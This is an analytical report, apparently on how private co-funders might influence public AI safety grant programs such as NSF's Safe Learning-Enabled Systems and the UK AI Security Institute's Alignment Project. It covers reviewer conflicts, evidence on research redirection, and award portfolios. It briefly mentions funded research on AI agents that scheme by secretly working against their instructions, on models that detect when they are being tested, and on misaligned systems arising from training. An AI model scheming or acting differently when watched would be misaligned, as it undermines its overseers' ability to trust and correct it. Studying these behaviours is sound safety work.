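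Applicants had few ways to notice a problem. Shortlisted teams could email the project's mailbox with concerns about their sponsor. Those rejected at the first stage, about 700 of the 800 applicants, received no individual feedback, whereas NSF sends applicants their reviews. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute did the first-stage reviews. The institute says its technical staff includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of them probably knew people at the companies and among the applicants.

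At least one member of the coalition has stricter rules for its own programs. ARIA (2024), the British government's agency for high-risk research, requires its program directors to withdraw from decisions about any party with which they have a real or perceived conflict of interest. A director who withdraws cannot see the proposal, and another director evaluates it. It is unclear whether ARIA asked for the same rule in the Alignment Project.

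The grant to LawZero shows why such a rule would help. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants, it listed this project first among three examples. It named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he also advises the Alignment Project.

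Bengio may have had nothing to do with the decision, and there is no evidence that he did. He is one of the world's leading AI researchers, so a panel with no ties to him might well have funded the same project. But the AISI staff who judged the first-stage application presumably knew that LawZero's founder was advising their program, even if he took no part in their discussions. And if he had advised AISI on its research focus before applications opened, he could have drawn attention to the kind of work LawZero does, even without a grant in mind.

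Barring advisors' organizations from applying would have avoided the question, but it would also have made advisors harder to recruit. AISI wanted advice from people who work on alignment, and many of them would refuse an unpaid or part-time role that made their colleagues ineligible for a £1 million grant. Publishing the recusals would have less of a downside. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it stated that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. A similar statement about Bengio and LawZero would have given readers most of what they needed to know.

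### Experts who know the applicants

Conflicts like these are hard to avoid because few people can judge technical work on AI safety, and a handful of funders support many of them. The outlet Transformer, which disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder, estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so many of the people best qualified to review them had probably applied or had a colleague who did.

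In Canada, at least three of the four projects that CIFAR paid for are led by people who hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang both hold one, according to Amii. So does Zhijing Jin, whose project on game-theoretic safety guarantees is among the four that Brooks lists. This is weak evidence of favoritism, since the chairs exist to support leading AI researchers in Canada and any competent panel would choose some of those researchers.

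An agency can accept reviewers with ties to applicants, or it can choose more distant reviewers who understand the work less well. The economist Danielle Li measured this trade-off in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), using more than 90,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

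Li had to separate the influence of reviewers from the quality of applicants, because applicants whom reviewers cite may just be better scientists. Permanent panel members serve for years and have more influence than temporary members with similar qualifications. Li therefore compared applicants who had the same number of reviewers who cite them, but different numbers of permanent ones. If applicants with more permanent reviewers do better with work of equal quality, the likely reason is the reviewers' influence. To judge quality, even for rejected proposals, Li measured how often others cited related work that applicants published at about the time they applied.

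Li found that NIH reviewers raised the chances of applicants in their own area beyond what quality justified, but were also better at telling strong proposals in that area from weak ones. The second effect was slightly larger. Li estimated that removing the influence of ties between reviewers' and applicants' work would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%.

For a safety panel, this is an argument against excluding everyone who knows the applicants. The argument is weaker for reviewers with ties to a co-funder. Li's reviewers had an intellectual link to the applicant, which gave them relevant knowledge. A reviewer whose salary comes from OpenAI or a foundation has a reason to please that funder, and being paid by it doesn't help the reviewer understand the proposal. Citations are also a poorer measure of quality in AI safety than in medicine. If one group of researchers writes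 most of the papers, it also supplies most of the citations, so a panel that favored that group would seem to have chosen well.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues, 2016) describes a different experiment, in which the researchers helped run a real grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 evaluators, who each scored 15 without knowing who had written them. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which the researchers identified by keyword combinations that had not appeared in the earlier literature.

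Li's reviewers knew whose proposal they were reading and the medical school's evaluators did not, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Experts may favor familiar applicants even though they judge familiar ideas harshly. If so, hiding applicants' names would reduce the favoritism while keeping the expertise. Anonymity would be difficult in AI safety, where a specialist can often guess the team from the idea, and impossible under rules like AISI's, which require reviewers to judge the team's track record.

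The penalty for novelty is a particular problem for the Alignment Project, which wanted to bring in economists, cryptographers and cognitive scientists. A proposal that applies auction theory to AI oversight combines ideas that alignment researchers rarely see together. AISI made innovation one of its five criteria, which may have offset some of the penalty. An economist on the panel could help more, because at least one reviewer would know the proposal's methods.

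### When reviewers disagree

Even reviewers without conflicts of interest may disagree about which proposals are best. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process. They gave 25 real cancer research applications to 43 experienced reviewers, two to four per application, and compared the ratings and comments the reviewers wrote before the panels met. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a number, so one might list several serious flaws and still give a good rating.

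All 25 applications were fairly strong. NIH had funded 16 of them at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. The study is therefore much better evidence of how well reviewers rank good proposals than of whether they can tell good proposals from poor ones. In the Alignment Project, its findings apply better to the final choice among shortlisted proposals than to AISI's first cut.

Adding reviewers reduces the noise if they agree at least a little. Let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same set of proposals. If *k* scores are averaged, the share of the variation in the average that reflects what the reviewers have in common is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.3, that share is 46% with two reviewers, 56% with three and 81% with ten. NSF's cut from three reviews to two makes the average noticeably less reliable. If *r* is zero, as Pier and colleagues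 found, adding reviewers doesn't help.

The formula treats agreement among reviewers as reliability, whether or not they are right. Ten reviewers from one school of thought would agree more often than ten from different schools, and their average score would look more reliable even if they all missed the same weakness. High agreement on a safety panel could therefore come from a narrow choice of reviewers.

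Noise in the scores also makes small interventions more powerful. If the scores barely separate the 50th proposal from the 70th, one more opinion can decide which of them gets the money. AISI's guidance allowed a co-funder to add its own score, and NSF's AI institutes program let companies comment on the finalists. Either kind of input can change many decisions near the cutoff without overruling a clear expert verdict.

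Program staff have the same opportunity. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, 2017) examines how they use it, based on internal records from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds high-risk energy technology. Program directors there see reviewers' scores but do not have to follow them. Among proposals with similar average scores, they tended to prefer the ones on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. For example, a director would more often choose a proposal scored 5, 3 and 1 out of 5 than one scored 3, 3 and 3, though both average 3.

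This could correct some of the bias against novelty, because an unusual idea is likely to divide a panel. An NSF officer could use the same approach to fund an odd but promising safety proposal. But a co-funder may also need only one enthusiastic reviewer, provided that the officer shares its view of the field. A panel whose members mostly have no ties to the co-funder is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems.

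ARIA's own AI safety program, Safeguarded AI, has strict rules for reviewers but gives its program director wide discretion. According to ARIA, all reviewers must be free of conflicts of interest and work at arm's length from the director. The director then recommends a set of projects that suits the program as a whole and must justify the choice internally. The director's own ties therefore matter more than any reviewer's, which is why ARIA's recusal rule applies to directors too.

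## Studies that measure whether funders can redirect research

Reviewers can only choose among the proposals they receive, so a co-funder's influence also depends on how researchers respond to money offered for a topic. Economists and other social scientists have studied this in medicine, national science programs and foreign aid.

No controlled study of jointly funded AI safety grants is known. The closest work on AI grant programs is *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), which reviews 40,514 funding notices that US agencies published from 2009 to 2024. It identifies 407 awards that fund AI and encourage grantees to use it, but only nine programs with review criteria or conditions specific to AI. The notices also revealed AI grants missing from federal spending records, so the same method might help find co-funded calls. But notices can't show what researchers would have studied without the money. Measuring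 that would require a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Jointly funded safety programs are also so few that other differences between them could hide a co-funder's effect.

A useful study has to distinguish researchers arriving from other subjects, relabeled work, and changes in how the agency spends public money, because the list of funded projects would look the same in each case. Suppose a new program pays for ten projects on robustness. The money may have attracted ten teams from other subjects, or the teams may have studied robustness for years and only reworded their plans to fit the call. Meanwhile, the agency may have moved its own money into the topic to match a co-funder, or out of it because the co-funder was now paying.

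### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

NIH, the US funder of medical research, runs open competitions, where scientists propose their own subjects, and targeted calls, which set money aside for a stated topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. About 140,000 scientists could have applied to the targeted calls. For each pair of a scientist and a call, Myers measured how similar the scientist's earlier papers were to the call's objectives and checked whether the scientist applied. Of about 20 million pairs, roughly one in 1,800 resulted in an application.

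Scientists mostly applied to calls close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity between the call and the scientist's work had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile did. Bigger budgets also attracted applicants, but much less. In one set of checks, Myers found that raising similarity by one standard deviation increased the chance of applying four to nine times as much as raising the call's budget by one standard deviation.

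Myers estimated that scientists would need about four times the expected funding to accept even a small change of topic, one standard deviation further from their past work. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The scientist would be equally happy to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys at normal funding, or to work on a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus at four times the funding.

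NSF offered at most $800,000 for a smaller project in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. For a grant of that size, the estimate implies $3.2 million, or $2.4 million extra. If the grant lasted three years, that would be an extra $800,000 a year, close to the extra $1 million a year in Myers's 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

The estimate is of expected funding, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A researcher with a 10% chance of winning $800,000 can expect $80,000 on average, and would want an expected $320,000 to change topic. A funder could provide this by offering $3.2 million grants at the same odds, or by keeping grants at $800,000 and funding 40% of applicants. Either way, a program with 100 applicants would cost $32 million instead of $8 million. It would probably cost even more, because a larger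 budget attracts more competitors and lowers everyone's odds. Open Philanthropy's $5 million increased the other $15 million planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems by only a third.

Adding money is therefore an expensive way to change what a given scientist works on. Changing the topic of the call is much cheaper, because different people then apply and the funder doesn't have to pay anyone to switch fields. A co-funder that helps write the call can change a program's portfolio a great deal even if no researcher changes direction.

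Myers's estimate may be too high for AI safety. NIH staff said they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", subjects on which the agency had no active grants. Scientists may avoid such subjects for other reasons, such as poor prospects of success, in which case the estimate would include that reluctance in the cost of switching. Biomedical researchers also need pieces of laboratory equipment that often cost more than $100,000 each, while a theorist in AI safety may need little more than time to read. Targeted calls may also be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that more productive scientists pursued them.

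### Applicants who change course without winning

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, looked at what researchers published after 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They compared each call's text with papers by winners, rejected applicants and similar researchers who hadn't applied. Applicants' work moved toward the topic of the call more than non-applicants' work did, but winners' work moved no more than that of rejected applicants.

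One explanation is that writing a proposal gives people new ideas and collaborators, which changes their plans. If so, a call for proposals would influence far more researchers than its budget can support. About 740 applicants to the Alignment Project received no grant, and some may have gone on to work on AISI's questions anyway. A co-funder that helped write such a call could influence researchers the coalition doesn't fund.

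Another explanation is that people apply because they have already decided to change direction. Matching applicants with similar non-applicants can't rule this out, because past papers don't reveal future plans. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, their result counts against the belief that the grant itself redirects people, because the rejected applicants moved just as far without it.

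Evidence from Norway and Switzerland is also discouraging for such a funder. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compares researchers who won targeted grants with researchers who won open ones. It reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed little.

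Relabeling existing work could produce this pattern. Suppose a researcher who writes three robustness papers a year wins a grant for robustness research. If the next year's three robustness papers all credit the grant, a funder that reads only those papers will think the program has succeeded, though the researcher is doing the same work as before. The pattern could also come from a real but small change, such as one new project in a busy laboratory. Telling these apart would require comparing the research questions and methods in the papers with those in the researcher's earlier work.

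The average may also hide large differences between programs. The wider project covers 100 targeted programs, including some from the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, according to Schneider's *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. RoRI warns that funders use the word "targeted" for programs with very different aims and designs. A strict call like Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which rejected whole categories of work, might redirect researchers more than a call that only names a broad theme. Even then, the effect may not last. Myers found that winners of targeted NIH grants first published close to the call's topic, then drifted away from it within a few years.

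### Private money after public cuts

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied what happens when researchers lose federal money and private funders replace part of it. They had records of every research grant at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017, including the people each grant paid. They identified 61 federal programs in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 researchers who depended on those programs with 16,700 who depended on programs without such a cut.

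After a cut, researchers' private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any private money, but their total funding fell by 14%. Private sources had provided only about 13% of research funds, so the increase replaced little of the loss. Researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and most of the lost papers were basic research. Their chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, while their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average level.

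The most likely reason is that companies attach different terms to their money. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or build a business on them, while company contracts often give the sponsor rights to inventions. More than 40% of patents owned by private companies belonged to the company that had funded the researcher. Babina and colleagues calculated that the share would be 1.6% by chance.

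These results suggest that the source of funding can change what researchers do with their findings, but they don't show that companies changed the topics. The data on papers cover only biomedicine, and the outcomes measured are patents, start-ups and publications. The results also apply poorly to a joint program in which the public agency helps set the terms. In Fairness in AI, for example, NSF's licensing rules kept Amazon from getting exclusive use of grantees' code.

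Studies of company funding in AI are more recent but less able to show cause and effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares papers by source of funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers mostly cited other industry-funded papers and cited more recent work.

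Companies may pick the best researchers or give them computing power that others lack, and neither would mean that the companies chose the topics. A better test would follow the same researchers before and after they first took company money. The citation pattern could still matter for joint programs, because agency staff who look for reviewers in reference lists would more often find people who have worked with companies.

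### Outside influence on public money

A private funder can also change how a public body spends its own budget, sometimes unintentionally. In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science research from $214 million to $123 million. According to Babina and colleagues, the government cited higher corporate funding of universities as one reason. If governments reason this way about AI safety, a co-funder's gift could reduce public funding for the field.

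Outsiders can also attract public money to a topic without paying for any of the research. Myers reports that Hegde and Sampat found that diseases Congress mentioned in NIH's budget documents often became the subject of targeted grants, and that lobbying by disease groups was a main cause of the mentions. NIH staff can weaken such requests by broadening them. When Congress asked for Zika research in 2016, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call on dangerous pathogens. A co-funder that asks an agency to fund a narrow topic may likewise see it included as one item in a broad call.

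Foreign aid is a closer parallel to a minority funder. Governments that support a body like the World Bank can pay into its general budget or earmark their money for a country or theme. Earmarked money often goes into a trust fund, a separate account for a stated purpose. According to SNIS (2020), a project summary from the Swiss Network for International Studies, donors who earmark money "circumvent the formal governing bodies" of the organization.

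Eichenauer and Reinsberg found in *What determines earmarked funding to international development organizations?* that earmarked aid to international organizations had quadrupled in two decades, to almost 20% of all aid. Reinsberg argues in *Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations* that donors use these funds to gain influence. A donor that provides 2% of an organization's income may have little influence on its board but could supply all the money in one trust fund. Canada's small earmarked contribution put it in a similar position in the Alignment Project.

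None of this proves that small donors change what the rest of the organization does. Eichenauer and Reinsberg studied why donors earmark, using data on what donors give. A test of influence would also have to track the organization's unrestricted money, because the organization could offset an earmark by moving that money elsewhere. The test would also have to separate donors with small shares from those with large shares, who have other ways to get what they want.

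*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) examines whether organizations perform worse when donors use earmarks to limit their discretion. A grant agency with several co-funders could also perform worse if its staff had to manage different rules and reports for each funder.

### Applying the results to AI safety

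The studies differ in which effects they can detect, and each is hard to apply to AI safety.

| Study | New people | Relabeled work | Public money moved | Main difficulty for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | Partly, from who applies and how far they move | No | No | Assumes a very large field |
| Mancuso and Broström | Partly, by comparing applicants with non-applicants | Partly, because it uses later papers and not proposals | No | AI topics change faster |
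| RoRI | Partly, from researchers' whole output | Best of the five, because it compares papers that credit the grant with the rest | No | Needs a record of earlier papers, which newcomers lack |
| Babina and colleagues | No, topics not measured | No | Only the reverse: private money after public cuts | Papers are biomedical |
| Eichenauer and Reinsberg | No | No | Partly, from what donors give | Donors are mostly governments |

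AI safety has changed so fast that a simple comparison of research before and after a program would be misleading. *Whose Safety?* (2026) traces the topics of safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Over that period, the share of papers about interpreting and understanding models fell from 56% to 33%. The share about defending models, making them robust, limiting their capabilities or working out possible threats grew from 18% to 60%. Work on agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, shrank from 18% to under 1%. Some years had fewer than 50 safety papers, so the exact shares for those years are unreliable, but the overall change is large.

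The change followed the spread of large language models, which can explain it without any grant program. A funder that started a robustness program in the middle of this period would have seen work on its topic grow quickly even if its grants had no effect. The change also suggests that topics in AI safety are less fixed than Myers's estimate would imply, though the figures don't show how much of the change came from established researchers switching topics rather than from newcomers.

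Myers's model assumes that no scientist's decision affects anyone else's chances, which is reasonable with 140,000 potential applicants. The assumption is a problem in AI safety because the field is small. A single large program can hire many of the available specialists, leaving other funders to compete for the rest. More money may therefore raise the cost of research before it increases how much gets done.

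In Myers's model, a scientist who ignores a targeted call can enter an open competition or not apply at all. An AI researcher can also leave the university for a company. If a company offers $300,000 a year more than a university, the difference over three years is $900,000. That is more than an entire $800,000 grant, most of which would go to students, computing and overheads. Few researchers will therefore choose a university for the money, though a grant might still persuade someone who values academic freedom.

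Newcomers may be easier to attract than established researchers. Myers's estimate reflects how hard it is for researchers to move away from past work, and a doctoral student has little to leave. A minority funder could therefore bring more new people into AI safety by paying for students and fellowships than by giving professors larger grants. This approach would take longer to show results, and companies may hire many of the students once they finish.

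## What the lists of awards show

If a co-funder steered a program, the winning projects may reflect its preferences. Award lists are also the fullest public record of these programs, because funders keep rejected proposals and most reviewers' names secret. The lists show fairly clearly which projects a program funded, but it is much harder to work out from them who wanted those projects.

### Counting the awards

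The table covers the four main joint programs and, for comparison, the privately funded AI Safety Fund.

| Program and round | Applications | Awards | Money announced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | Not known | 11 | $10.9 million | $990,000 |
| Fairness in AI, 2022 | Not known | 13 | Up to $9.5 million | Up to $730,000 |
| ReDDDoT, first round | Not known | 44, for 37 projects | Over $18 million | About $490,000 per project |
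| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | £27 million | £450,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 | Over 100 | 11 | Over $5 million | Over $450,000 |

The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of its applicants, and the AI Safety Fund funded less than 11%. NSF did not give the number of applications when it announced the awards in its three programs, so the 11 winning teams in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could have been chosen from a small pool or a large one.

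The National Science Foundation announced 11 awards totaling $10.9 million under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Given the call's limits on grant size, at least three must have been larger grants. Three larger and eight smaller grants at the maximum amounts would total exactly $10.9 million, though the agency had planned at most five smaller ones. It had also set a second deadline, in January 2024, and the planned budget left about $9.1 million for that round, enough for nine awards of average size. No announcement of awards from that round is known, so the 2023 list may cover only about half of the program.

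Fairness in AI had three cohorts. For the last one, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced 13 awards worth up to $9.5 million. That figure probably includes Amazon's share, because NSF had planned to spend only about $10 million of its own money over all three years. NSF's public listings leave out Amazon's share, so if the two funders split the cost evenly, the listings for this cohort would add up to about $4.75 million, half the true total.

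NSF reported 44 teams for ReDDDoT, the responsible technology program. But institutions that share a project can each have their own award number. A project on privacy in AI training data accounts for four of the 44 awards, and three other projects account for seven more. Counting each shared title once gives 37 projects. The funding amounts support the lower count. NSF capped full projects at $1.5 million, planning grants at $300,000 and workshops at $75,000. At those limits, 37 projects would cost $18.7 million and 44 would cost $28 million.

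The same project can also be listed twice when a researcher changes universities. Suppose a researcher with an $800,000 grant moves with $300,000 unspent. NSF may close the old award and make a new one for the remainder. Anyone who adds up the original amounts would then count two projects and $1.1 million. Matching titles and researchers' names catches most of these duplicates, but counting award numbers does not.

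### Topics in the two safety programs

The next table sorts projects by their main aim, based on titles and published summaries. It includes all 11 awards from the 2023 round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and 11 of the Alignment Project's 60 awards, all 11 of them described in announcements by AISI, CIFAR or the winners' institutions. AISI links to a full list of awardees, so others could extend the count.

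| Category | What it includes | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project (11 of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and control | Proving, monitoring or enforcing limits on what a system does | 7 | 1 |
| Robustness | Finding or preventing failures in rare or unfamiliar conditions | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Studying what happens inside a model | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment theory | How training, incentives or design lead to unintended behavior or prevent it | 1 | 8 |
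| Social effects | Harm to people or institutions, such as bias | 0 | 0 |

Most of NSF's projects are close to traditional engineering. Researchers at Princeton University, for example, proposed a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes to keep it safe. The three robustness projects are meant to detect unfamiliar data, protect power systems during rare events, and find realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail. Only Harvard University's project falls under alignment theory. It concerns theoretical assurances that generative AI will behave as intended, and it could also count as verification.

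Only two projects, Harvard's and one led by UCLA, clearly concern AI systems that generate text or other content. Open Philanthropy had filed its gift under risks from advanced AI, and by 2023 such systems were among the most advanced in public use. The small number of projects about them is some evidence that the foundation did not steer the final choice toward its main concern. The awards fit better with the call's requirement for end-to-end guarantees and with the backgrounds of the NSF staff who ran the program.

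The known Alignment Project awards have a very different focus. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of them. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a project on what data a system needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. A third Stanford team is testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of system training will produce.

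Several projects apply economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying "memory design". Developers can build an AI system to forget things, which lets them shape its behavior in a way they could not with people. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports a grant to Smolin, of the Toulouse School of Economics, and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University for work on misalignment and trust between people and AI.

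Brooks's descriptions show that the four projects CIFAR paid for are more varied. Linglong Kong will examine whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety mechanism, and Yonatan Kahn will study how models learn, using simulated particle physics data for which the right answers are known. Both projects count here as alignment theory. Bei Jiang's method for estimating failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure counts as robustness, and Zhijing Jin's work on guarantees for groups of AI agents counts as verification and control.

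Some of these classifications are debatable. LawZero's Scientist AI counts as alignment theory because the UK AI Security Institute describes it as a system that is safe by design, but the project is also meant to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect. UCLA's project counts as verification, but its summary also lists preventing bias and aligning systems with human values as goals, so a keyword search would put it in three categories.

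A bigger problem is that the 11 Alignment Project awards are not a random sample. Three are at Stanford, five are Canadian and none is British, probably because some institutions publicize their grants more than others. The share of all 60 projects on alignment theory could be anywhere from 13% to 95%, depending on how many of the other 49 are on it.

### Topics in the two broader programs

Six of the 13 Fairness in AI titles from 2022 concern general methods or theory. Two concern medicine, two concern speech recognition or translation, and the other three concern graduate admissions, juvenile justice, and auctions and pricing. Speech, translation and pricing matter to Amazon but are also ordinary academic subjects. Logistics, the example in the 2019 call that most resembled Amazon's business, appears in none of the titles. Its absence is weak evidence against Amazon's influence on the portfolio,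 since applicants may have ignored the example or reviewers may have rejected any proposals that used it.

In ReDDDoT, 20 of the 37 titles mention AI. The others range from phosphorus pollution to quantum technology, and the only title with the word "safety" is about materials. Counting the whole $18 million as AI safety funding would therefore overstate how much private foundations and NSF have jointly spent on it.

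### Who received the money

The 11 awards in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems went to teams from 14 US universities and one university research institute. NSF's eligibility rules excluded companies and foreign institutions, so this pattern is not evidence of what reviewers or Open Philanthropy preferred. ReDDDoT was somewhat more open in practice, with six of its 44 awards going to organizations other than universities, including the Mozilla Foundation and the research institute Data & Society.

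Applications to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries, and the UK government says the winners came from eight. This doesn't show a preference for those eight, because the number of applications from each country is not public. At a success rate of 7.5%, a country with two applicants would usually have no winners.

LawZero is based in Montreal but is not among the four projects CIFAR paid for. Another coalition member was therefore willing to support Canadian research, and might have funded some of those four even without Canada's earmark.

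If grantees had received earlier funding from a co-funder, that could reveal a preference for familiar people, though the CIFAR chairs among the Canadian grantees are only weak evidence of one. Checking this for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems takes more work because NSF announced the winners by institution, without naming the lead researchers. Someone would have to find the names in individual award records and match them with Open Philanthropy's grants.

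A program's own list of funders can also omit organizations that support its grantees separately. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) credits grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is not a listed member of the coalition. This does not show that Coefficient Giving influenced AISI's choice, and the paper does not make clear which grant came first. Many good applicants will have received Coefficient Giving's money, so a useful test would compare how often winners and rejected applicants had its support, but only the winners are public.

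### Programs without a private co-funder

The Systemic Safety Grants are a natural comparison for the Alignment Project because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran them too, with public money. AISI wanted those grants to make society more resilient to AI, so applicants had a reason to propose work on social and economic systems, rather than on models as in the Alignment Project. The two portfolios would probably differ a lot even if no private funder had joined either program.

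Canada offers a closer comparison, because CIFAR also runs grants that only the federal government pays for. One of these projects aims to improve information integrity and AI literacy. Its team includes people from the AI company Goodfire and the non-profit FAR.AI, so a project funded only by the government can still involve people from outside academia. CIFAR also supports Gillian Hadfield's work on alignment through debate, one of the methods that AISI's agenda covers in most detail. Canada's government-funded program therefore funded at least one subject prominent in AISI's agenda without money from a company or foundation.

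NSF has also funded alignment work through its ordinary programs. *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment* is a project under CAREER, NSF's scheme for early-career faculty. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences, to design AI that copes with users who disagree. Duchi's project in the Alignment Project deals with a related problem. One award is too few to tell how common such work is at NSF, but the agency did not need a private partner to fund this project.

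Private funders also support work that looks typical of NSF. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects on formal verification of software and on "conformal" safety assurance for language models, which uses statistics to put limits on error rates. One of the University of Pennsylvania's NSF awards funds a similar approach for systems that learn by trial and error. Schmidt Sciences is a member of the Alignment Project, so a verification project in that program could reflect Schmidt Sciences' preferences, AISI's agenda or simply a strong proposal.

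The AI Safety Fund's awards are more distinctive. The Frontier Model Forum lists a grant to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its instructions, and one to the California Institute of Technology for detecting dangerous proteins. Both address threats from highly capable models, the concern that led AI companies to create the fund. But the fund had asked for proposals on agents and biosecurity, so these grants mainly show that applicants responded to those requests.

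### A gap of 20 points

Programs this small can differ a lot by chance. The Systemic Safety Grants have 20 projects and the Alignment Project has 60. Suppose a full classification found that 4 of the 20 projects (20%) and 24 of the 60 (40%) were about robustness. That difference could arise by chance, so it would not be enough to conclude that AISI's partners had doubled the attention to robustness.

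The usual test compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce if both programs had the same underlying share. Together they have 28 robustness projects out of 80, or 35%. The calculation is:

z = (0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/20 + 1/60)) ≈ 0.20 / 0.123 ≈ 1.6

The difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, which by convention requires a *z* of at least 1.96. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 10% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from no real difference to one of about 40 points. The same shares in programs of 30 and 90 projects would just reach significance.

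One debatable classification could also change the result. If one of the four robustness projects in the smaller program were counted as verification, the shares would be 15% and 40%, and *z* would rise to 2.05, making the gap statistically significant. Testing all five categories also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 23% if the tests are independent. Anyone who classifies the awards should therefore fix the categories and the main comparison in advance, and have two people sort the projects separately without knowing who paid.

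Alignment theory accounts for 1 of 11 awards in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and 8 of the 11 known awards in the Alignment Project. According to Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small numbers, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference is less than 1 in 100. But the test assumes that only chance determined which of the 60 Alignment Project awards became public. The difference could partly reflect which universities publicize their grants.

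### The call, the applicants and the selection

Even a large and certain difference between two portfolios would not show what caused it. Suppose NSF received 100 proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, of which 64 were about verification and control and nine were about alignment theory. A panel with no preference between topics would, on average, have funded seven on verification and control and one on alignment theory, which is the mix on NSF's list. If only 30 of the 100 proposals had been about verification and control, the same list would mean that the panel strongly favored them. Telling these cases apart would require the rejected proposals, which are secret.

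Even if the panel was neutral, a co-funder could still have influenced the awards through the call, which may have attracted those 64 proposals. The programs also drew on different people. NSF's call suited engineers who already worked on robots and control systems, while AISI sought economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists from around the world.

Applicants describe their work in the call's terms, which makes the call's effect harder to measure. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won a two-year Alignment Project grant to study whether models can tell that someone is testing them. This is the project counted as interpretability in the table, because it includes methods for probing a model's internals. The institute says the work will advance six of the program's priority areas. The team may have chosen the subject because of the UK AISI agenda, or it may have found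 that a project it already wanted to do fitted many headings. The researchers' earlier papers and grant applications would help show which explanation is right.

The following records would separate most of the possible causes:

| Data | What it would help to establish | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applications by topic at each stage | Whether the mix of winners came from the applicants or the selection | NSF, AISI |
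| Scores and decisions for proposals near the cutoff | Whether staff or a co-funder departed from reviewers' advice | NSF, AISI |
| The funder or funders of each project | Whether members of a coalition chose different kinds of work | AISI and its partners |
| Drafts of the call, with comments | Whether a co-funder changed what applicants could propose | The agency and the co-funder |
| Applicants' work before and after the call | Whether the program changed research or relabeled it | Anyone, for published papers |

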